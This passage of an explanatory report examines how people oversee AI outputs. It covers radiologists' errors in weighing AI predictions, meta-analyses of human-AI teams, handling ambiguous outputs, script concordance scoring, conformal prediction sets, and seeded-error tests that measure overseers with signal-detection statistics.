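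Average accuracy stayed flat because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and less accurate when its prediction was in the middle of the range. The AI also made radiologists more accurate when they had been unsure, and less accurate when they had been confident that a condition was absent. Someone who combined evidence correctly would not, on average, do worse after receiving more of it, so the radiologists must have made some kind of error.

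### Grether's model and two kinds of neglect

To find the error, Agarwal and colleagues used a model that the economist David Grether proposed in 1980. It puts a weight on each source in the log-odds sum:

log-odds(belief with AI) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log-odds(belief without AI)

For someone who updates correctly, b and d both equal 1. In automation neglect, b is smaller than d, so the person gives the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own. The reverse is called automation bias here, a narrower use of the term than accepting wrong advice.

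The second error, signal dependence neglect, is using a likelihood ratio that treats the AI's prediction as independent of the person's own evidence. A radiologist who has already looked at the X-ray should instead judge how informative the prediction is given what they saw there. Correlation neglect, a term from earlier research, is a special case.

Estimating the weights requires each radiologist's opinion of the same patient with and without the AI. In one part of the experiment, 33 radiologists diagnosed every patient under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between repeats so that they would forget the patient. In another, 35 radiologists assessed 50 patients without the AI and then again with it.

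The best-fitting model included both errors, with b = 0.26 and d = 0.88. Radiologists therefore treated AI evidence worth 4 to 1 as if it were worth about 1.4 to 1, and their own 4 to 1 evidence as if it were worth about 3.4 to 1. Two models in which radiologists allowed for the overlap fitted clearly worse. This modelling was not preregistered. The weights also varied between radiologists, and 48 percent of them did improve with the AI.

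### Why only one of the two errors makes help harmful

A person with automation neglect alone moves in the right direction but not far enough. Suppose a radiologist starts at 30 percent, the correct combined figure is 60 percent, and they move only to 40. If the threshold for treatment is 50 percent, they make the same decision as they would have without the AI, so the AI has done no harm. If the threshold is 35 percent, their decision changes, and it changes to the correct one. Underweighting the AI wastes some of its value but can't make a decision worse. (The proof assumes that d is exactly 1, which is close to the estimate.)

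Signal dependence neglect can move someone in the wrong direction. For example, a radiologist sees a shadow that could indicate a condition 10 percent of patients have. She puts the chance at 60 percent, and the AI's estimate, which is also based on the shadow, is 30 percent. If the AI usually gives a much higher figure when such a shadow is present, 30 percent is evidence against the condition, and she should go below 60. A radiologist who ignores the overlap would treat 30 percent as evidence for the condition, because it is three times the base rate, and with the estimated weights would go up to about 67 percent.

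The real radiologists showed this pattern. When the AI's prediction was between 20 and 60 percent, seeing it raised the average probability they gave, while correct updating would have lowered it. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that ignoring the overlap moved radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5 percent of assessments. In those cases, the AI's help increased their average error by about 4 percentage points. In the 25.1 percent of assessments where the researchers' model implied that radiologists would move in the right direction but not too far, the AI's help reduced their average error by 9.5 points.

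Urging radiologists to trust the AI more would not fix the problem. Most of them did not overweight the AI, but doing so could also have caused harm by making them adjust their estimates too far. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), a theoretical paper, shows that when a person ignores the overlap between the AI's information and their own, trusting the AI more increases both the benefit from its new information and the double-counting of what they already knew.

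In an interview with MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy, Moehring suggests two remedies. People could be trained to combine probabilities, which he calls hard, and AI systems could be trained to concentrate on information that the human isn't already using. The second remedy would reduce the overlap between the human's information and the AI's, so treating them as independent would be more accurate.

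Radiologists sometimes use AI better than this. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), 8 of 11 radiologists met the study's standard for well-calibrated confidence with AI support, but only 2 did when working alone.

### The same errors in other tasks

People also underweight AI advice in simpler tasks. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 Americans to judge whether the people in 160 photographs were over 21. Participants gave a probability, saw whether an AI judged the person more likely to be over or under 21, and could then revise their answer. They left it unchanged 79 percent of the time. In a fitted version of Grether's model, participants gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.51 and their own evidence a weight of 0.78.

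The model fitted these people less well. If the AI's errors were independent of the participant's, its record justified multiplying the odds that someone was over 21 by 2.75 when it said "over 21". That would raise an estimate of 50 percent to 73 percent, but an estimate of 5 percent only to 13 percent. But people moved further when the AI contradicted a strong opinion than when they had been unsure. They may not have fully believed their extreme answers, which would make sense because such answers are often too extreme. Kovach and colleagues also told about half the participants how accurate the AI was and how often it gave each verdict. This barely changed how people updated their estimates, so an organisation can't assume that giving overseers accuracy figures will teach them to weigh the AI's advice.

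In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that participants underweighted the AI mainly because they overrated their own information, and less because they distrusted the AI. Better calibration should therefore help, and Martin's (2026) reanalysis of the 227 radiologists, *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, supports this. Among radiologists with similar unaided accuracy, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more from the AI. Less accurate radiologists also gained more, though some of that may be chance, because anyone who scored unusually badly without the AI would tend to score better the next time anyway.

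### When people plus AI beat the better of the two

A person working with an AI can do better than the person alone but still worse than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

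People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). The second result depended on which was better. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate this, with the same interface and an AI that was equally accurate in both:

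| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The people who assessed hotel reviews were barely better than chance, so they had little basis for deciding when to overrule the AI.

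Newer evidence again shows losses, after an earlier result suggested they might be a feature of older systems. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered only generative AI, with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 comparisons from 54 experiments, because most studies never tested the AI alone, and it was −0.20 without outliers. AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction, and humans checked only 30 papers at each stage.

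The better-of-two benchmark is also slightly too strict. It uses whichever score was higher in each experiment, so chance tends to inflate it but not the combination's score.

Medical studies of language models suggest the same conclusion, but their evidence is less certain. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of 50 physicians, in which those with a language model scored 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, reviewed ten studies and found that clinicians with a model did not consistently beat the model alone, though most of the estimates were too imprecise to support firm conclusions.

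How people and AI work together seems to matter. In the 2024 analysis, human-AI combinations did better at creating content than at choosing between options. For example, in *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, 30 health professionals rated explanations for medical validity and preferred AI drafts revised by a physician to texts written by a physician or an AI alone. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people who worked with an AI interactively scored 16 to 24 percentage points higher than they did alone, and gained even on questions the AI couldn't solve by itself. In a second dataset, where people just received the AI's advice, they gained nothing on the questions it got wrong. Most oversight is more like the second case, since the overseer has to judge a finished output.

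Feedback may matter as well. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants were told the right answers. When people received explanations without feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When people received both, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30) but too uncertain to rule out no effect. No study had varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap. Still, the result fits the earlier finding that people learn to correct for an AI's misleading confidence if they see the outcomes.

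These analyses measure average performance, but improving that isn't always the goal of oversight. When a missed fault would be disastrous, an overseer who follows the cost rule will reject many sound outputs. They may score lower than the AI on accuracy and still prevent more harm.

### What a person adds to a far more accurate AI

Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95 percent of the time and a person 70 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the AI is right 89 percent of the time, so the person should almost never overrule it based on their opinion alone.

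Disagreement between the person and the AI is still a useful sign that the AI may be wrong. The AI is wrong about 2 percent of the time when they agree and 11 percent of the time when they disagree. They disagree on 32 percent of questions, which include 70 percent of the AI's errors. If a reliable specialist rechecked only those questions, the error rate would fall from 5 percent to 1.5 percent.

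This depends on the errors being independent. If the person mostly goes wrong on the same questions as the AI, disagreement catches few errors. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2023) describes research on statistically combining human and AI predictions. That research found that a less accurate partner can improve the result as long as the gap in accuracy is below a threshold. The less the two partners' predictions correlate, the larger the gap can be. A combination can therefore fail because the person had nothing to add, or because they used what they knew badly. Training can help only in the second case.

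A person can also know more than their average accuracy suggests, for example when they have a clinical history that the AI lacks. The AI's accuracy varies too. When it gives its answer a probability of only 60 percent, independent evidence that favors the other answer by 7 to 3 is enough to reverse the decision.

Agarwal and colleagues used their data to work out who should decide each case, assuming that a radiologist costs $10 per patient. For airspace opacity, one of the two main conditions they studied, the AI should decide almost every case alone if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If a miss is costly enough, radiologists should take part in 51 percent of cases, but in most of those they should decide without seeing the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined evidence correctly, they should see the prediction in many more cases. Similarly, in the fact-checking experiment,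 letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about and sending the rest to people captured nearly all the benefit. Showing those people the AI's prediction added almost nothing.

This division depends on the AI's confidence being reliable, so an organisation would still have to check a random sample of the cases where the AI is confident.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models whether a person, an AI, or a person assisted by the AI does best as the AI improves, when the person ignores the overlap between the AI's information and their own. With little overlap, even a weak AI helps. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the person do worse because they double-count the shared information, but a stronger one helps. With high overlap, the best option is always the person alone or the AI alone. In all three cases, a strong enough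 AI eventually does best alone, unless people get better at using it. These results are mathematical, not observed, but they show that an organisation would need to measure how much of the AI's information the overseer already has.

### When another check is worth its cost

An overseer can usually check an AI output further before accepting or rejecting it, for example by rereading the source or asking a colleague. A check is worth doing if it reduces the expected loss from the final decision by enough to outweigh the time, effort or money it takes.

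In the translation example, suppose that passing a faulty output carries a loss of 1 unit and rejecting a sound one a loss of 6. If the chance of a fault is 80 percent, the expected loss is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for passing the output and 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 for rejecting it, so the overseer should pass it. Suppose a colleague can first check the output, with a hit rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. If the overseer follows the colleague's verdict, the expected loss is 0.8 × 0.1 × 1 from missed faults plus 0.2 × 0.1 × 6 from wrong rejections, or 0.2 in total. The check lowers the expected loss from 0.8 to 0.2, so it is worth up to 0.6 units.

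The same check would be worthless if the chance of a fault were 30 percent, because the overseer would pass the output whatever the colleague said. Even if the colleague reported a fault, the probability would rise only to 79 percent, below the 86 percent threshold. Checks are generally most valuable near the threshold, where it takes the least new evidence to change the decision.

People don't necessarily direct their effort this way. Participants in the fact-checking experiment put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. This saves time when the AI is right, but leaves people with less independent evidence for catching its confident errors.

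Overlap also affects the value of a check. At 80 percent, a finding of a fault changes the decision only if it multiplies the odds by more than 1.5. A finding from a colleague who goes back to the original email may well do that. A finding from a second AI model trained on much the same data as the first may not, even if that model is as accurate as the colleague, because it will tend to repeat the first model's mistakes.

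## Handling outputs with more than one defensible reading

Checking the original email helps only if it contains a fact that settles the matter. Some doubts about AI output remain after everyone has seen all the facts, and a percentage can't settle them either.

Sometimes the request was unclear. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes a puzzle in which a person tells an AI to place "the pink spiral piece", but two of the AI's pieces fit the description. The AI may be almost certain that it has placed a pink spiral piece and still have placed the wrong one.

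Qualified experts sometimes disagree about the right answer. Two specialists, for example, may classify the same image of cervical cells differently. If an AI that sorts these images by how abnormal the cells look gives a 70 percent chance that a cell is abnormal, the figure doesn't show whose judgment it predicts.

The answer can also depend on values or context. *Beyond Quantification* (Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who keeps returning with vague, changing complaints, which might indicate domestic abuse. An AI system can estimate the probability of each medical condition. But whether the note it drafts should mention possible abuse depends on the patient's safety and wishes, and on what could happen if the wrong person read it.

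### Whether numbers can capture this kind of doubt

Delacroix and colleagues distinguish missing knowledge from hermeneutic uncertainty, which exists when people can legitimately interpret the same situation in different ways. A teacher can quantify a student's grasp of grammar, but not whether the student's unusual reading of a religious theme reflects weak analysis or a different cultural background.

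They also argue that professional standards keep changing as professionals discuss them, so a system's designers can't fix the right categories in advance. They worry that a display full of numbers draws attention to whatever is measurable, and that professionals may gradually lose the ability to notice the rest. They propose that the members of each profession decide together how AI systems express doubt. For example, a system that comments on essays could mark which comments concern a disputed interpretation and which concern technical errors. The paper is an argument and doesn't test any of these proposals.

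Disagreement among experts can be counted. If 12 of 20 specialists call a cell abnormal and 8 call it normal, an overseer can see from the split that a second reading exists and how common it is. Researchers can then check whether an AI's uncertainty matches the experts' disagreement. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* did this by comparing an AI's lists of possible categories with the labels that several experts had given each image. The AI's lists reliably included the true category but often added unlikely ones.

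This reply works well for expert disagreement, but less well for the other two cases. A panel could estimate what most people mean by "the pink spiral piece", but it's easier to ask the person who said it. In the abuse case, the doctor needs to know why the panel disagreed, and a vote of 12 to 8 for recording the suspicion doesn't show that. The minority may have missed a symptom, or they may have noticed it and worried more about the patient's safety.

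### The abilities involved

The overseer first has to notice that a second reading exists. Suppose an AI summary states that "sales rose 4 percent last quarter". A manager assumes the comparison is with the previous quarter, but the system used the same quarter a year earlier. Nothing in the sentence alerts the manager to the other reading. *Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (2026) argues more generally that users may not realise an unhedged answer still requires interpretation.

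An overseer who has noticed both readings has to work out what each would mean for the decision before choosing between them. If the manager would order the same amount of stock either way, they don't need to find out which reading is right.

If the difference between the two readings matters, the manager needs to ask a question whose answer depends on the reading. "Which period did you compare it with?" is such a question, but the answer to "Is the 4 percent correct?" could be yes under both.

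The last ability is knowing when to stop checking. If competent people who have all the facts still disagree, more checking won't help, and the overseer has to choose a standard or pass the case to someone with the authority to choose one.

Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, in *Imagining and building wise machines*, describe similar abilities as part of human wisdom. They focus on problems that calculation can't solve, for instance because the values at stake don't fit on one scale or because nobody can list the possible outcomes. The abilities include intellectual humility (awareness of what one does and doesn't know), seeking other perspectives, and balancing different people's interests. One of their examples is a leading cardiologist who consults a junior colleague who knows more about the patient's history.

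### Ambiguity aversion

Economists use "ambiguity" more narrowly, for situations in which the odds are unknown. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns. One contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other contains 100 balls in an unknown mix of red and black. A person bets on a colour, draws a ball from one of the urns, and wins a prize if the colour matches.

Many people would rather bet on an urn known to hold half red and half black balls than on one with an unknown mix of the two, whichever color they bet on. No single set of probabilities can justify both choices. Preferring the known urn for red implies a belief that red has less than a 50 percent chance in the unknown urn, and preferring it for black implies the same about black, but the two chances must add up to 100 percent. These people are avoiding unknown odds, which is called ambiguity aversion.

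An ambiguity-averse overseer could reject useful AI output. Suppose an insurer's staff make errors in 10 percent of letters. The AI's error rate on a new type of letter is between 2 and 14 percent, and nothing favours either end. The best estimate is 8 percent, so using the AI would mean about 20 fewer letters with errors per 1,000. The overseer might instead treat the rate as 14 percent and send every letter to the staff. This prediction is based on how people bet, and real overseers may have other reasons for distrusting an AI.

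Planning for the worst case is sometimes reasonable. Suppose an AI looks at a photo of a patient's skin and lists two possibilities, psoriasis and melanoma, without saying how likely each is. A biopsy counts as a loss of 1 whatever the diagnosis, and missing a melanoma counts as a loss of 100. The largest possible loss is 1 with a biopsy and 100 without one, so a doctor who wants to limit the worst case orders the biopsy. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) describes a proof by Kiyani and colleagues that choosing the action with the smallest worst-case loss is the best rule for a cautious person who has only such a list.

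The worst-case rule can still waste effort, because a doctor who follows it orders a biopsy whether the chance of melanoma is 5 percent or 0.2 percent. At 5 percent, skipping the biopsy has an expected harm of 5 units, so the biopsy is worthwhile. At 0.2 percent, the expected harm is only 0.2 units, and the biopsy isn't worth doing.

### Questionnaires and bets

In tolerance-of-ambiguity questionnaires, people rate their agreement with statements about disliking vague situations or preferring clear answers. The questionnaires are quick, but they rely on self-report and measure an attitude. The manager who misread the sales figure might be comfortable with ambiguity and still have failed to notice it here.

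Bets like Ellsberg's measure what people do. A researcher can lower the number of red balls in the known urn until the person no longer prefers it. Someone who switches at 40 red balls out of 100 is giving up 10 percentage points in their chance of winning to avoid unknown odds. However, participants are told which odds are unknown, so the bet can't test whether they notice ambiguity by themselves. It also doesn't test how people interpret wording, so a person could avoid unknown odds but be very good at spotting a second meaning.

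### The script concordance test

The script concordance test, used in medical education, comes closer to the overseer's job. It measures how people revise a judgement in an uncertain case when they receive new information. Its questions have no single right answer, unlike those in a test where overseers look for planted errors. Each answer earns credit according to how many members of an expert panel chose it.

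*Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2018) includes a sample case about a 63-year-old woman who arrives at an emergency department with weakness on her left side. In one question, examinees imagine they were considering a brain metastasis, a tumour that has spread from elsewhere, and then found that a CT scan without contrast dye was normal. They rate how this changes the hypothesis on a scale from −2 to +2.

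The usual scoring rule, which Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, set out, divides the number of panel members who chose an answer by the number who chose the most popular one. Suppose a panel of 18 doctors answered as follows (the votes are invented):

| Answer | Panel votes | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| −2: ruled out or almost ruled out | 3 | 3/10 = 0.3 |
| −1: less likely | 10 | 10/10 = 1 |
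| 0: neither more nor less likely | 5 | 5/10 = 0.5 |
| +1: more likely | 0 | 0 |
| +2: certain or almost certain | 0 | 0 |

An examinee's score is the average credit over all questions, as a percentage. Fournier and colleagues recommend about 20 cases with three questions each, which take an hour, and at least 15 panel members when the stakes are high. They stress that an answer of 0 means the new information makes no difference and shouldn't be used to mean "I don't know".

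In the table, someone who knows nothing about brain tumours can get half the credit by answering 0. Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013), in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores*, reanalysed one set of results and found that a person who answered 0 to everything would have beaten most real examinees, and that people could also raise their scores a lot by never choosing −2 or +2. They concluded that this way of scoring "cannot be recommended".

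The earlier data came from a test with only eight panel members, so Lubarsky and colleagues repeated the check on three tests with panels of 16 to 42. Answering 0 throughout did less well on these tests, scoring 0.7 to 2.2 standard deviations below the average, but it still did much better than random guessing. On the radiation oncology test it scored 52 percent, about the same as medical students who had answered properly. Real examinees didn't seem to use this strategy. The researchers suggest that 0 should be the panel's most common answer on fewer than 10 percent of questions, but the test would then be a weaker measure of whether people can recognise irrelevant information, a skill an overseer needs when reading an agent's long record.

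In *The script concordance test*, Custers (2018) doubts that the limit would work for long, because students would learn to avoid 0 instead. His more basic objections are that the scoring treats the majority's opinion as the truth, and that examinees lose credit for an answer some experts gave, without learning why. He also objects that the format encourages people to consider one hypothesis at a time, although evidence for a rival diagnosis makes the current one less likely. He would keep the test for teaching but not use it to pass or fail anyone.

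The panel's answers may also contain plain mistakes. Perdrix et al. (2026) asked 16 experienced physiotherapists to justify their answers to 21 cases. Of the 336 answers, 37 seemed inconsistent with the expert's own justification, though the evidence was weak for 20 of these. A statistical check for unusual answers missed all six of the clearest inconsistencies. Some of the spread in a panel's answers is therefore error, which weakens the argument that counting expert judgements captures legitimate disagreement.

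The script concordance test remains in use, and researchers now give it to AI systems as well. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models, includes 750 script concordance questions from 10 datasets. A version for overseers could measure how a new finding changes their view of whether an AI's draft is sound, but it would first need a better scoring rule.

### When the AI offers several answers

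Conformal prediction is a common way to produce a list of candidate answers, called a prediction set. The designer chooses how often the list should contain the right answer, say 90 percent of the time. The system then uses past cases with known answers to find a probability cut-off that would have kept the right answer on the list that often. If the cut-off is 15 percent and the AI gives three diagnoses probabilities of 92, 5 and 3 percent, the list contains only the first. If the probabilities are 45, 35 and 20 percent, it contains all three.

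The 90 percent is an average over many cases. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* explains that this doesn't give each list a 90 percent chance of containing the right answer, and lists for some kinds of case may contain it much less often. Some people decide on an answer and then check whether it is on the list, while others consider only the listed answers.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered trial of these lists with 450 people. Participants identified objects in oddly angled photos, emotions in online comments, or types of names in sentences. They worked with no help, a list of exactly three answers, or a conformal list whose length varied. Both kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often.

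On all three tasks, people who saw the variable lists were more accurate than those who saw three answers. On the emotion task, they were right 59 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for those who saw three answers. The benefit was greatest when the list contained a single answer, so much of it seems to have come from learning when the AI was sure. The result is therefore weaker evidence that people are good at choosing among several candidates. On two of the tasks, the AI's top answer was more accurate than the people it was helping.

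Another experiment had less favourable results. Zhang and Kamali (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, found that on easy images, variable-length lists were no better than a single answer or a fixed-length list, and sometimes worse. The variable-length lists had some advantage on images unlike the AI's training images, especially when the lists were short.

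### When the AI declines to answer

An AI can also abstain, giving no answer when it has little to offer. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) studied how abstention affects people's response to later advice. In the preregistered experiment, 455 people made eight financial decisions, each with two equally good options and several worse ones. One group always received advice. The other group was told that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and received no advice on two of the first six decisions.

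On the last two decisions, the AI recommended a good option that differed from each person's own choice. Among people who rated their financial skills highly, abstention raised acceptance of this advice from 38 to 53 percent. Among the others, acceptance fell from 73 to 68 percent, which could be due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that confident people find it tiring to keep comparing the AI's advice with their own opinion, and that abstentions give them a rest.

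The AI abstained at random, its advice was always good, and participants never learned whether they were right. The confident participants therefore had no evidence that the AI had become more reliable when they became more willing to follow it. If an AI is sometimes wrong, the same increase in willingness could lead overseers to accept more errors.

### When the AI misreads the request

Poelitz and colleagues studied how people respond after an AI picks the wrong puzzle piece. They showed 210 people recorded exchanges in which a person gave an instruction and an AI reported what it had done. The AI had chosen the right piece 36 percent of the time. Participants said whether they would accept the move or step in, for example by asking the AI to explain.

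| What people saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message plus a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The description plus hedges placed only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The description plus hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and the AI's board | 65% | 30% |

People couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones using the original message alone. The AI often just repeated the instruction, which fits either pink piece. Hedging only the wrong moves helped a great deal, but the researchers could do this only because they already knew which moves were wrong. When hedges were based on the AI's own uncertainty, they also appeared on right moves, and people rejected many of those moves.

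The AI's uncertainty was a poor guide because it responded to only one of the two sources of ambiguity. It rose when instructions were vague, but barely changed when the researchers surrounded the intended piece with similar ones, even though errors rose from 19 to 50 percent. The AI tended to settle on one look-alike instead of treating them all as possible answers. The models also rarely asked which piece the person meant. When working from images, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification after 3.5 percent of instructions, GPT-5.5 after 6.2 percent and GPT-5 after 16.7 percent.

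Participants judged recordings and couldn't get a reply from the AI, so the study doesn't show how well people would repair a misunderstanding in a live exchange. Still, the precise description reduced acceptance of wrong moves by about a quarter without making people reject more right ones. Giving such a description also doesn't depend on the AI detecting its own errors. An organisation could have its AI systems state exactly which file, patient or time period they used, so that an overseer can check this against what the request meant.

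## Testing oversight on the task itself

The direct way to test whether a person catches the errors a particular AI system makes is to give them outputs with known errors and count how many they catch. Numeracy tests, calibration exercises and script concordance questions each measure one part of an overseer's job, but not whether the person catches those errors.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* contrasts such tests with checklists. An auditor can quickly check that overseers have had training, know about automation bias and can reach a stop button. A hospital could pass on every item and still have overseers who miss most errors. Asking people how much they rely on the AI isn't a good substitute either. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's self-reported reliance correlated at 0.425 with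 how often they followed the AI's recommendation, so it accounted for only 18 percent of the variance in how often they followed it.

### Running a seeded-error test

Suppose a hospital wants to test how well two radiologists, Ana and Ben, oversee an AI that labels each head scan as showing a bleed or not. The test has five steps.

1. Choose cases with known answers. The hospital picks 100 old scans for which later scans or surgery revealed whether there was a bleed.
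2. Record the person's own judgement. The radiologist looks at each scan without the AI, answers yes or no, and says how confident they are.
3. Show the AI's output. Its answer is right for 80 scans and wrong for 20. The wrong answers are seeded errors, known faults that the test's designer has placed among sound outputs. The radiologists don't know which answers are wrong.
4. Record the final decision, again with a confidence rating.
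5. Repeat with the AI absent. The radiologists judge a second set of equally hard scans alone.

The first answers in step 2 can't fully replace step 5, because they may not stay independent of the AI. In the experiment by von Felten and colleagues, people's first answers drifted towards the diagnosis that a skewed model kept giving. The hospital can run one AI-free set before the test and another after it to see whether working with the AI changed the radiologists' own judgement.

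Seeding errors is harder when the output is text, because they have to resemble the AI's own. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, describe a commercial test they are developing, in which candidates do office work with a live AI. When they told the AI to state a falsehood about a candidate's materials, it refused, and its explanation sometimes revealed the planned error. They now use code to alter the AI's finished draft. The alterations copy two errors common in machine-written summaries: adding something the source doesn't contain and leaving out something relevant. The draft also contains true but surprising statements, so a candidate who "corrects" everything that seems odd loses credit.

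If candidates can use an AI to do the checking, the test may measure the AI instead of the candidate. When Peh and colleagues gave their model a faulty draft along with the source, it corrected every error in all 15 runs. One of their remedies is to switch the AI off once the candidate has handed in the work, then ask the candidate questions about the work. An answer counts as right if it correctly describes what the work says, even where the work is wrong. This distinguishes a candidate who made a mistake from one who doesn't know what they handed in. So far, Peh and colleagues have tried their grading rules only on simulated candidates.

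### Two overseers with the same accuracy

The table shows invented results for Ana and Ben. Each was right about 80 of the 100 scans before seeing the AI's answer.

| First answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | Right (switched) | 8 | 15 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong (kept) | 8 | 1 |
| Right | Wrong | Right (kept) | 14 | 7 |
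| Right | Wrong | Wrong (switched) | 2 | 9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 4 | 4 |

Both got 86 scans right with the AI's help, but other measures show that they oversee it very differently. Here z is the bell-curve position used earlier to calculate d', and rejecting the AI's answer means giving the opposite one.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | AI errors rejected / all AI errors | 14/20 = 70% | 7/20 = 35% |
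| False-alarm rate | Right AI answers rejected / all right AI answers | 8/80 = 10% | 1/80 = 1.25% |
| Sensitivity index, d' | z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) | 0.524 − (−1.282) = 1.81 | −0.385 − (−2.241) = 1.86 |
| Flagging threshold, c | −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] | 0.38 | 1.31 |
| Weight of advice | (final − first) / (AI's − first), averaged over disagreements | 10/32 = 0.31 | 24/32 = 0.75 |
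| Relative AI reliance | Switched from wrong to right / all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice | 8/16 = 50% | 15/16 = 94% |
| Relative self-reliance | Kept a right answer / all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice | 14/16 = 88% | 7/16 = 44% |

### Detection and the flagging threshold

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed treating oversight as signal detection, for unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. On this view, Ana and Ben are about equally good at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, since their d' is almost the same. But Ben's c, which measures reluctance to flag an answer, is much higher, so he needs more evidence than Ana before he overrules the AI.

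The cost rule for rejecting an output also sets the best flagging threshold. Peh and colleagues give it in a form that simplifies to:

β* = (share of sound outputs / share of faulty outputs) × (harm of a false alarm / harm of a miss)

β* is the likelihood ratio that the evidence of a fault must exceed before the overseer flags an output. In the test, if both mistakes are equally harmful, β* is 80/20 = 4. A person's actual cut-off is e raised to the power d' × c, which comes to about 2 for Ana and 11 for Ben. Ana therefore flags too readily and Ben too reluctantly, and the two faults happen to cost them the same accuracy.

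But if missing an AI error does ten times as much harm as wrongly overruling the AI, Ana's 6 misses and 8 false alarms do 68 units of harm, while Ben's 13 misses and 1 false alarm do 131. To close this gap, Ben needs to know how much harm a miss does and lower his threshold for overruling the AI. Unlike a radiologist with a low d', he doesn't need more training in reading scans.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found that an AI's design can shift the threshold without changing accuracy. They asked 290 British adults whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, some with help from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time. A "hit" meant spotting a real theme, not catching an AI error. Accuracy and d' didn't differ significantly between the versions of the tool, but people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say the theme was there than people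 without AI. Those who could explore the evidence without seeing a recommendation had about the same threshold as people without AI. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible, but their "experts" were members of the public who knew more about such puzzles.

Small tests can make d' impossible to calculate, because z is infinite if someone catches every error or raises no false alarms. The usual correction changes the hit rate to (hits + 0.5) / (errors + 1) and adjusts the false-alarm rate the same way. When errors are rare, this can inflate low scores. A person who accepted all 100 of the AI's answers would get a corrected d' of about 0.5, despite catching nothing. Researchers should therefore check low scores on such tests against the raw counts.

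### How far people follow advice

Weight of advice measures how far someone moves their estimate towards the AI's. If a radiologist first puts the chance of a bleed at 30 percent, the AI gives 80 percent, and the radiologist then revises to 45 percent, the weight is (45 − 30) / (80 − 30) = 0.3. With yes-or-no answers, the weight can only be 1 for switching to the AI's answer or 0 for staying. It is undefined when the person's first answer matches the AI's, because the denominator is zero.

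Whether a high weight is good or bad depends on how accurate the AI is compared with the person. According to the model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a tendency to accept advice helps when the AI is more accurate and can hurt when it is less accurate. When the two are equally accurate, it is best to favor neither. Ana and Ben are each as accurate as the AI, so Ana follows it too little and Ben too much.

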